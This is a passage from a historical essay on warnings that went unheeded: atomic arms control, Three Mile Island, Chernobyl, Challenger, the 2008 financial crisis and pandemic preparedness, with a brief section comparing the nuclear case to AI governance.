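| Szilard's petition, 17 July 1945 | 20 days | 49 months |

The petition came too late to affect the bombing of Hiroshima. The Franck Report was in effect also too late, because the Interim Committee had already reached its conclusion. All four warnings came at least four years ahead of the arms race. The Franck Report was the most specific and comes closest to an unheeded warning, while Bohr's warnings were early but gave little detail.

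### Two plans for international control

Governments did not seriously take up international control until after the war. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as the main drafter, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The committee saw "little hope" in an agreement that merely outlawed atomic weapons.

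*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains how the plan was meant to work. The consultants believed that inspectors could not adequately police nationally owned plants. An international Atomic Development Authority would therefore own the world's uranium and thorium, along with every plant that could make material for bombs. Any national plant of that kind would then be evidence of cheating. The Authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that none gained a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another isotope to make it useless for weapons. Denaturing does not reliably work, as other scientists pointed out soon after the plan was published.

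The plan had no automatic punishments and depended on openness to give other countries time to react to a violation. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. In June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Under his version, violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

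The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan failed. Talks continued without agreement until the Soviet test.

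The order of steps toward international control was difficult for both sides. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's proposed sequence would have disarmed the only country with bombs before anyone could check on the others. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed much of what Stalin most wanted to hide.

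The argument over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could choose whether to go to war regardless of the Security Council's rules. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that the talks would have failed even without some of the causes. Stalin was committed to his own bomb, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the American lead to last for decades. The scientists' forecast could have made a difference to the American position, since walking away is much less attractive to someone who expects a Soviet bomb in four years than to someone who expects it in twenty.

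### Why action was slow

Secrecy delayed planning for international control. The consultants who wrote a plan in 1946 needed only two months, and Oppenheimer thought even that was too long. A similar group could have finished one before Hiroshima if Roosevelt had asked for it when he met Bohr, but only a few people were allowed to know that the problem existed.

Secrecy also kept bad estimates from being challenged. Groves based his estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so outsiders could not examine his reasoning. The project's rules kept insiders who disagreed, such as Bush, from speaking out. The rules even kept American officials from knowing their own government's decisions. After Roosevelt died, they had no authenticated copy of his agreement with Churchill, and Stimson had to ask the British for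 one. It arrived with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

The effect of the programme's momentum on the decision to use the bomb is harder to measure. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion, and many of its scientists had joined for fear of a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* had scheduled the first bomb for about 1 August, and the air force dropped it on 6 August. Franck and his colleagues expected people to argue that taxpayers deserved a return on their money. This shows that they felt the pressure to use the bomb, but not that it determined Truman's decision.

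Scientists also had no regular way to reach the people who made the decisions. Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the president. Frankfurter was not supposed to know about the project, and Roosevelt then spent part of his meeting with Bush asking how Frankfurter had found out. Even Bush, who thought that too close a partnership with Britain could damage relations with Russia, did not say so because Cherwell was in the room. A better channel would have given Roosevelt an accurate account of Bohr's proposal, and might have gotten Szilard's petition to Truman.

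An earlier warning would not have removed probably the most important obstacle, the rivalry between the two countries. A British minister could have banned asbestos without asking a foreign government, but international control of atomic energy needed Stalin's consent, and by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The lead-time test assumes that an adequate response exists and takes a finite time. If Stalin would never have agreed, no warning about the arms race could have come early enough to make international control possible.

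### Did leaders weigh the warnings and reject them?

There is a good case that political leaders and their advisers did consider the scientists' warnings. Churchill thought the bomb would help Britain and the United States hold the Soviet Union in check, so he feared an arms race with a long Western lead less than Bohr did. The short note he initialled with Roosevelt recorded a decision. Stimson repeatedly reconsidered how to deal with Moscow. In late 1944 he wanted political concessions in exchange for atomic information, but by September 1945 he had given up on that and favoured a direct agreement. The Interim Committee's advisers considered a demonstration of the bomb. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said in 1964 that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have succeeded.

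This reading fits Churchill better than the others. Roosevelt rejected a proposal that Bohr had not made, and Truman had not seen the petition, so he could not have rejected it. What the leaders believed when they made their choices also matters. A leader who turns down a treaty because he expects a twenty-year monopoly has considered the warning, but has weighed it against a bad estimate. Oppenheimer thought an early approach would still have been worth making, because it might have cured Americans of their delusions about secrecy.

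### The comparison with AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several cite Bohr and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to show that governments can seriously consider radical proposals in a crisis. Others cite Szilard's earlier attempts to keep fission research secret, which one study judged a limited or ambiguous success. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend that technical experts learn politics, and that governments involve these experts in strategic decisions and be wary of secrecy. They also suggest looking for allies among officials close to retirement, since Stimson proposed his agreement with Moscow just before he left office.

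People have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. A RAND study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's advantage. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for controls on AI, stresses how reluctant states are to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Each lesson is plausible, but if several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, the case can't show which one matters most, and a fairer plan might have failed too.

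Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful even where they differ, because a difference can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This argument is reasonable when applied to institutions. Uranium is physical and scarce, and other countries can detect a bomb test, whereas companies develop most AI and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Some researchers therefore propose controlling the advanced chips needed to train models, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

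The differences between the atomic and AI cases matter more for judging warnings. Franck and his colleagues predicted that another country would repeat what their own project had nearly finished, so they could estimate from experience how long it would take. Nobody has that kind of experience with a catastrophic loss of control of AI. The leaders of 1946 had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act.

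One difference between the atomic bomb and AI could make agreement on AI easier. The bomb gave its owner power over rivals, so Stalin had good reason to want one even if he fully believed the scientists' warnings. An AI system that escapes everyone's control is of no use to the country that built it. A government would therefore have a selfish reason to hold back, but only if it believed that the danger was real and that it could not get the technology's benefits without that danger.

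## Warnings that stayed inside organisations: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Challenger, 1975 to 1986

Engineers at two nuclear power programmes and one space agency had an easier task than the atomic scientists, who had warned presidents about an arms race that had not begun. The engineers had observed the fault itself, and they reported it to people in their own industry who could have acted without a treaty or a new law. But none of the warnings reached the people who needed them, and in each case operators then lost control of the machine.

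### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, to let excess pressure out of a reactor's cooling system. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for over two hours. The operators thought it had closed, because a light on their panel showed that it had received the signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reconstructed what followed.

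The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in one tank, the pressuriser. With the valve above it open, the level in that tank rose even as the system lost water and pressure. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling, so when emergency pumps started automatically, they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was left without water, and the casings of about 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed. Little radioactive iodine escaped, but the Commission put the cost at $1 billion or more. It found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow from the pumps.

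Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level rose, the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. But that reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes.

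Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues that November suggesting clearer instructions for the company's customers. A colleague in customer service replied that the operators had followed their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He proposed a rule for when operators could safely cut the flow.

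Customer service worried that Dunn's rule might cause overfilling. In August one of its managers, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch, who ran another engineering group, to settle the question. Karrasch thought it was routine and passed it to his staff. The warning stopped there, nearly eight months before the accident. Dunn's argument had not been rejected, but nobody was responsible for answering it by a given date.

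Two other warnings also failed to reach the power stations. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed American reactors, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, worked out how the level could rise while the pressure fell. His analysis reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither passed it on. The President's Commission found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing. Once its staff labelled a problem "generic", meaning it applied to several plants, they could license any one of those plants without solving it.

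The warning was early enough to pass the lead-time test comfortably. A letter to a few power stations would have been an adequate response, and Babcock & Wilcox had more than a year to send one.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an operator at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed a button to shut down the station's fourth reactor during a test. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that power was rising too fast, and the reactor soon exploded. The control rods that the button sent into the core were part of the cause.

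A reactor produces power when neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them normally reduces power. At Chernobyl, however, each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power rose at the bottom of the core.

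The absorbing part of the rods was entering at the top by then, but the core was so large that its top and bottom behaved almost like separate reactors. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so when extra power boiled more water, the power rose further.

One rod would have made little difference, but the operators had raised almost all of the reactor's 211 rods. The rules required them to shut down if the absorption still available in the core fell to the equivalent of 15 rods. Calculations after the accident put it at 8. A Soviet commission found that at 7 rods the shutdown system would speed up the reaction during the system's first eight seconds of operation. The commission's report appears in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a study by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

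The first precursor was an accident in November 1975 at Leningrad, the first power station with this type of reactor. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, but a commission at the ministry responsible for the reactor's design evidently suspected the design itself, because in 1976 it asked for work on a faster shutdown system. Staff at other power stations did not learn the real cause. They did receive the 15-rod limit, which according to Nuclear Engineering International entered the rules after the Leningrad accident. But they thought the limit was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core, and did not know that breaking it could disable the emergency shutdown.

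In late 1983 engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the rod effect directly. That winter engineers also found it at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. The institute in charge of the science called the effect extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many could be fully raised. In 1984 the chief designer told all the power stations with such reactors that he intended to set a limit of 150 fully raised rods, but he never did. According to the IAEA's advisers, there was a widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and "apparently the matter was forgotten".

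This warning got no further than the chief designer, who announced a restriction but did not order it. The Soviet regulator was in a poor position to press him, because until 1984 it was a division of the ministry that designed the reactors. There was enough time to act. The engineers had measured the effect more than two years before the accident, and within six weeks after the accident the authorities announced that all full-length rods would stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core and that the 15-rod limit would double.

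Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the staff had caused the accident by breaking a rare combination of rules. They left out the rod effect, which they first acknowledged the following year. The IAEA's advisers accepted this account at first, but in 1992 they moved much of the blame to the design. They still criticised the operators for raising so many rods and for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that it would have been better to build the reactor to its own design standards than to explain its dangers to the staff.

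Experts also disagree about what started the surge. One view, reported in Nuclear Engineering International alongside the rod effect, is that the cooling pumps were slowing down and the extra boiling was enough to start it. The IAEA's advisers argue that the cause of the surge hardly matters, because the rod fault could have caused the accident and had been known about for years. That is a fair judgement on the warning. The danger from boiling was also known, since tests at Leningrad had been measuring it from 1973.

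### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, which were built in segments with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the fault back to 1977, when tests showed that pressure at ignition opened the joint slightly, although its designers had expected pressure to close it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, complained in memos about the design.

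In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with an O-ring partly burned away. A year later NASA formally recognised that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, so the failure of one seal could destroy the shuttle, but flights continued. In tests, rings with cuts about three times as deep as the burn had still held, and engineers treated this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, objected that the rings were never supposed to burn at all, and that any burning showed the engineers did not understand the joint.

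In January 1985 a shuttle launched after a cold night with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), and gas blew past some of them, leaving black soot. After a flight that April, engineers found that gas had burned through the first O-ring in another type of joint and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each one.

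On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote to the company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He wanted a full-time team on the problem. The company formed one, but its members soon complained that they could not get the help they needed.

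The memo was a private company document. As with BSE, people who received the warning weakened it before passing it on. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the joint was a serious problem but that flights could safely continue.

Shuttles did not fly with a redesigned joint until September 1988. Boisjoly wrote his memo only six months before the accident, which was too late for a new joint but early enough to stop flying or to fly only in warm weather. Whether a warning passes the lead-time test therefore depends on which measure people have in mind. Thiokol and NASA were working on the redesign and treated the quicker measures as unnecessary.

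### The teleconference

The forecast for the night before launch was well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C). They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to spring back and fill the gap as the joint opened. In a teleconference that evening, Lund recommended waiting until the rings reached at least 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

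Mulloy attacked the reasoning and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said that the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Then a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, without the engineers, to recommend launching. Mulloy did not pass the warning on to the officials above him who gave the final approval.

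The engineers' data looked inconsistent. Their charts described two flights in which gas had blown past the rings between segments. One was the cold launch at 53°F, but the other was at 75°F (24°C), which suggested that temperature did not matter. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left far more soot and that it was blacker, but when Marshall asked him to quantify the difference, he could not. The proposed limit also looked arbitrary, because one chart listed four ground firings at temperatures from 47°F to 52°F.

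Nobody that evening presented the flights without O-ring damage, which the Rogers Commission later added to the comparison. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, 3 had damaged O-rings, as did all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 4 coldest flights would all be among the 7 with damage would be about 1 in 300.

Even this chart would not have proved that Challenger would be lost. The Commission knew which variable to plot and chose its dividing line after seeing the data, so the chart is prone to hindsight bias. The launch was also more than 20°F colder than any before it, and every earlier flight with ring damage had returned safely. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. They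 put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. On those figures, a delay was clearly justified, even though the launch was still likely to succeed.

In earlier reviews, contractors had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly. Boisjoly and Lund both told the Rogers Commission that this time they had to show that it was unsafe. The data were too thin to show either, so the side with the burden of proof was going to lose the argument that evening.

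### Incubation periods

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents. He found that the large disasters had an "incubation period", often years long, in which no one noticed or connected a growing number of events that contradicted people's beliefs about a danger. The information was scattered among groups, or people discounted it because it came from outsiders or did not fit what they expected.

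Three Mile Island fits this well, because engineers in three organisations had understood the problem and the operators had never heard of it. Chernobyl fits in part. The staff held a false belief about the 15-rod limit, but the designers knew the truth without needing anyone to connect the facts for them. Challenger fits worst. NASA and Thiokol noticed the burned O-rings, measured them and discussed them before one launch after another.

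Turner also studied only accidents, so he left out the unanswered memos that no accident followed. An investigator can use his theory to decide where to look after an accident, but it would have given Karrasch little reason to single out Dunn's memo from the rest of his mail.

### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island for the President's Commission and developed his ideas in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are both complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the way the systems are built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

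Events in the control room at Three Mile Island support Perrow's view. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind, and the operators took more than two hours to work out that the valve was open. But the combination of failures was foreseeable. It had already happened at Davis-Besse, and Dunn had described how it could happen again. The President's Commission added that a 1974 government risk study had rated small leaks like this one much likelier than the large ones on which the NRC concentrated. By that study's figures, the United States should have expected such an accident within the 400 or so reactor-years it had accumulated. Perrow could reply that a letter from Babcock & Wilcox would have prevented this accident but not others, which may be true but is hard to test.

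The Chernobyl reactor was very tightly coupled, with alarms sounding three seconds after operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Its complexity explains less of the accident, because engineers had already identified the control rod fault and proposed remedies. Challenger hardly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents, since one part failed in the way a specialist had predicted, and Perrow himself did not count it as a normal accident.

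His theory implies a limit on what warnings can do. If nobody can foresee a combination of failures, nobody can warn of it in a memo, and the only protection is to simplify the system or do without it. In these three cases, however, people had described the failures in memos before the accidents.

### Normalisation of deviance

After years of studying NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design does not allow for, such as a burned O-ring. They investigate, find a reason to think it tolerable and record it as an acceptable risk. They then compare the next problem with this new standard instead of the original one. Each step is small and has a technical argument behind it, so nobody seems to be abandoning safety at any single meeting.

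Both power stations show traces of this. At Three Mile Island, leaking valves had kept a drainpipe hot for some time before the accident, so the operators could no longer tell from its high temperature that a valve was open. Chernobyl's staff ran the reactor below the 15-rod limit for more than six hours on the day before the explosion, and nothing happened. But the warnings themselves were handled differently. Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox repeatedly examined Dunn's concern and came to accept the risk he had raised, and the Soviet designers put the rod effect aside because they thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

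### Were the managers to blame?

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame for Challenger on managers. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also thought NASA's top officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation to launch. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen, he holds particular managers at Thiokol and NASA responsible.

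Vaughan began with a similar suspicion, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had followed the rules. Mulloy's waivers were a standard procedure. Under the reporting rules, as she read them, he did not have to tell his superiors about a dispute settled at his own level. Marshall always demanded numbers, and a contractor who brought a weak chart could expect rough treatment. The engineers had also supplied many of the calculations used to justify accepting burned rings.

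Her account is convincing for the years up to 1985, when nobody was hiding anything and almost everyone agreed to fly. It is less convincing for the evening before the launch, when the engineers no longer accepted the risk and unanimously said so. Hardy had told Thiokol's managers that their refusal would stop the launch, and no rule obliged them to change their minds. NASA's culture helps explain why Mulloy pressed them so hard, but Mason could have backed his engineers.

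The two readings lead to different remedies. If the fault lay with a few managers, NASA could replace them, and by the end of the 1980s the main figures at Marshall had gone. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The design did not allow for foam to come off, but foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The new managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem.

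## Public bodies that warned without effect: the financial crisis and Covid-19, 2005 to 2020

Bert Dunn and Roger Boisjoly warned people inside their own industries, and the public learned of their warnings only after the accidents. Some public bodies, by contrast, have a duty to warn governments, and they publish much of what they find. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had this duty before the financial crisis of 2008, as did the World Health Organization (WHO) in the Covid-19 pandemic of 2020. They could give advice but had little or no power to make anyone follow it.

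### Central banks and the credit boom

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, belongs to the world's central banks and provides them with research, banking services and a place to meet. In the *Introduction* to its June 2005 annual report, the BIS described two earlier cycles in which credit, asset prices and investment boomed and then collapsed. It thought the world was "well into the boom phase" of a third, which had moved from shares into houses after 2001. Very low interest rates were encouraging investors to borrow more and buy riskier assets for a better return.

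The economists also offered a more comforting explanation, that financial upsets were a passing stage while people got used to low inflation and freer markets. They titled the introduction "so far, so good", and wrote that the health of most industrial countries' financial systems seemed to have "improved significantly" and that rising household debt was "worth watching".

Two years later, the BIS's *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), published on 24 June, gave much the same message. It listed four concerns: higher inflation, a deeper American slowdown, disruptive swings in exchange rates, and asset markets so "priced to perfection" that any shock might have unexpected consequences. The BIS admitted that it could not say how likely these were or how they might combine. Regulators could find a reason to act in the report's statement that tighter conditions "would seem called for", and a reason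 to wait in another chapter, which said that banks' profits were adding to "already healthy capital cushions".

The press made the warning sound more urgent. In *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree*, Evans-Pritchard (2007) wrote in the Daily Telegraph that the world was more vulnerable to a 1930s-style slump than most people understood. Naked Capitalism (2007), a finance blog that reprinted his article under the same title, predicted that other newspapers would cover the story but not prominently. Less than seven weeks after the report came out, the markets in which banks lend to one another began to seize up.

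The Bank of England also mixed warnings with reassurance. Its *Financial Stability Report* of July 2006 listed the financial system's main weaknesses, including low rewards for taking risks and heavy household debt. By April 2007 the Bank thought the system had become more vulnerable to a sudden change in conditions, but still judged British finance to be highly resilient. That September, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing from the markets. A separate regulator had supervised individual banks since 1997, so the Bank of England could publish its worries about how banks funded themselves but could not order any bank to change.

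Its governor, Mervyn King, complained about this in a June 2009 speech, comparing the Bank to a church whose congregation came for weddings and burials but ignored the sermons in between. He said warnings were unlikely to change behaviour that people found highly profitable. Parliament later created a committee inside the Bank that could give the regulators binding directions, but its powers took effect only in 2013.

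The BIS's 2005 warning came two years before the financial crisis began and more than three before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. That was probably too late for new international rules on bank capital, since the previous set had taken about five years to negotiate. But it was early enough for other measures, such as restricting abusive mortgages. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had held the power to do this since 1994, but adopted broad rules under that power only in July 2008. The warning was weak because it did not say which lenders or loans were dangerous, or what anyone should do about them.

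### The IMF's reassurance

The IMF reviews the economies of its member countries, usually once a year, and publishes two regular surveys, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Countries that borrow from the IMF have to accept its conditions. The United States and Britain were not borrowing, so they could ignore its advice.

It told them very little that was unwelcome. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the IMF's management, later collected what the organisation had said before and during the crisis:

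| Date | The IMF's view | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | A slowing housing market's effect on the financial sector "is likely to be limited" | American house prices were close to their peak |
| April 2007 | Global economic risks had declined since the previous September | Lenders to risky borrowers were already failing |
| August 2007 | The economic outlook was "very favorable" | Lending between banks was seizing up |
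| Summer 2008 | "The worst news are behind us" | Lehman Brothers failed in September |

The IMF had also praised the United States for its light regulation of finance and recommended the American and British approach to other rich countries.

The IMF's own chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, had given a much better warning. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that new financial products could leave countries more exposed to turmoil than before. He said a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and set off a liquidity crisis, in which even sound institutions cannot raise cash. He thought this unlikely but very costly, and called for closer supervision. The IMF put his speech on its website but changed neither its work programme nor its surveys. Evaluators heard that most of his colleagues considered markets inherently stable, and that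 some resented his taking the lead on financial matters. As with Dunn's memo, nobody was clearly responsible for following up the warning.

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* did mention many of the risks that later materialised, but it did not say how large they were and carried cheerful headlines. In a survey, almost half of the IMF economists who worked on particular countries said they seldom or never used the report. The IMF's reviewers did not analyse risky American mortgages in their report on the United States until July 2007, more than six months after the trouble had surfaced.

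### Why the IMF did not warn

Lamdany and Wagner's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) evaluated whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses behind the crisis and told its members about them. It did not blame the IMF for failing to predict the crisis's date or size. It found that the IMF had mostly failed to notice the weaknesses and tell its members, and it gave several reasons.

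One was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question shared assumptions. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline banks and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. They thought the main danger was a collapse of the dollar and paid most attention to evidence about that. They also tended to assume that American and British officials, who had better data and many more economists, understood their own banks.

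IMF departments also kept to themselves. One senior employee described the organization as "little fiefdoms". Colleagues from other departments commented on drafts so late that the drafters had already settled their views and changed little.

The third was fear of contradicting important people. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, senior staff said that strongly expressed contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for an orthodox forecast that turned out wrong. Economists expected management to side with a large member country in any dispute. One said that you could not speak truth to the authorities because "you're owned by these governments". Staff were blunter with smaller countries. Some large governments, though not the American one, openly pressed staff to soften their language.

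The evaluators nevertheless concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, "with the possible exception of self-censorship". But self-censorship may have been the main political constraint. An economist who expects to lose an argument with the US government will leave it out of the draft, and the government then does not need to apply pressure. The lack of open interference is therefore weak evidence that the IMF was free to say what it thought.

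In their 2011 reply, IMF staff accepted the main criticism but objected to parts of the explanation. They said that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation", and that a more diverse staff would not necessarily have helped, because financial experts from many countries and backgrounds had also missed the crisis. The few who saw it coming were mostly macroeconomists trained at American and British universities. This is a good reply to the proposal to diversify the staff, but it does not excuse ignoring Rajan, who was one of those few and already worked at the IMF.

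The two sides also disagreed about data. Staff said they could not see what banks held off their balance sheets, or how debts linked banks to each other. The evaluators answered that in April 2008 the IMF had estimated losses of up to $1 trillion without receiving any new data. But market prices had fallen sharply by then, which gave staff information that nobody had in 2006.

The evaluators wanted the IMF to be readier to stress risks in the largest economies. The staff's best objection was that this could lead to routine lists of dangers, more false alarms, and less attention to any one warning. The BIS's list of four concerns suggests that the staff were right about lists. In his speech, Rajan instead explained step by step how a crisis could develop, which gave regulators something they could check.

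A clearer warning may not have achieved much. When the IMF published its $1 trillion estimate, senior officials in some rich countries called it alarmist. The IMF had earlier proposed a joint consultation among governments on financial risks, but it never took place because too few of the countries concerned supported it.

### Exercise Cygnus

The British government had a more specific warning about pandemics than any regulator had about banks. From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people from the government, the health service and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, set out 22 lessons in its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) and judged that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Local organisations lacked joint plans, demand for services exceeded supply, and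 planners doubted that social care could cope, according to BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020), published after a leak to The Guardian.

The warning reached people who could act on it. In February 2017, a subcommittee of the National Security Council commissioned a programme of work that drew on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, according to a government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The government later said, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus*, that it had accepted all 22 lessons and acted on each. One of those actions clearly mattered, because it shortened the response time in the lead-time test. Participants had recommended preparing emergency legislation in advance, so officials drafted a pandemic flu bill. In March 2020 they adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which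 Parliament passed in six days.

Other work went unfinished because staff were moved to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in her first report, in July 2024, that this had taken people away from pandemic planning. Her larger criticism was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy, which dated from 2011, was for flu and assumed that the authorities could not stop the disease from spreading, only deal with its consequences. She recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

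Cygnus had the same limitation. Its designers had not intended it to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission, according to a government statement of October 2020 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). Acting promptly on all 22 lessons would have given care homes better plans, but not a system for tracing the contacts of infected people. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, was more relevant to Covid-19. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, and participants asked for plans on quarantine and self-isolation. Officials evidently gave it less weight than the flu exercise.

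### The WHO's declaration

Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts. In 2020 this was the WHO's highest alarm. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in Wuhan, but could not agree on whether it was such an emergency. Some members thought it was too early to say, and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and none at all. The committee met again a week later, on 30 January, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that day. He knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China.

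The WHO's member states later asked for an independent review, chaired by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The Independent Panel found in *COVID-19* (2021) that doctors in Wuhan had quickly spotted the unusual pneumonia in late December, but that the treaty's procedures were much too slow for a fast-moving virus. Common Dreams (2021) reported that the Panel thought the declaration should have come on 22 January.

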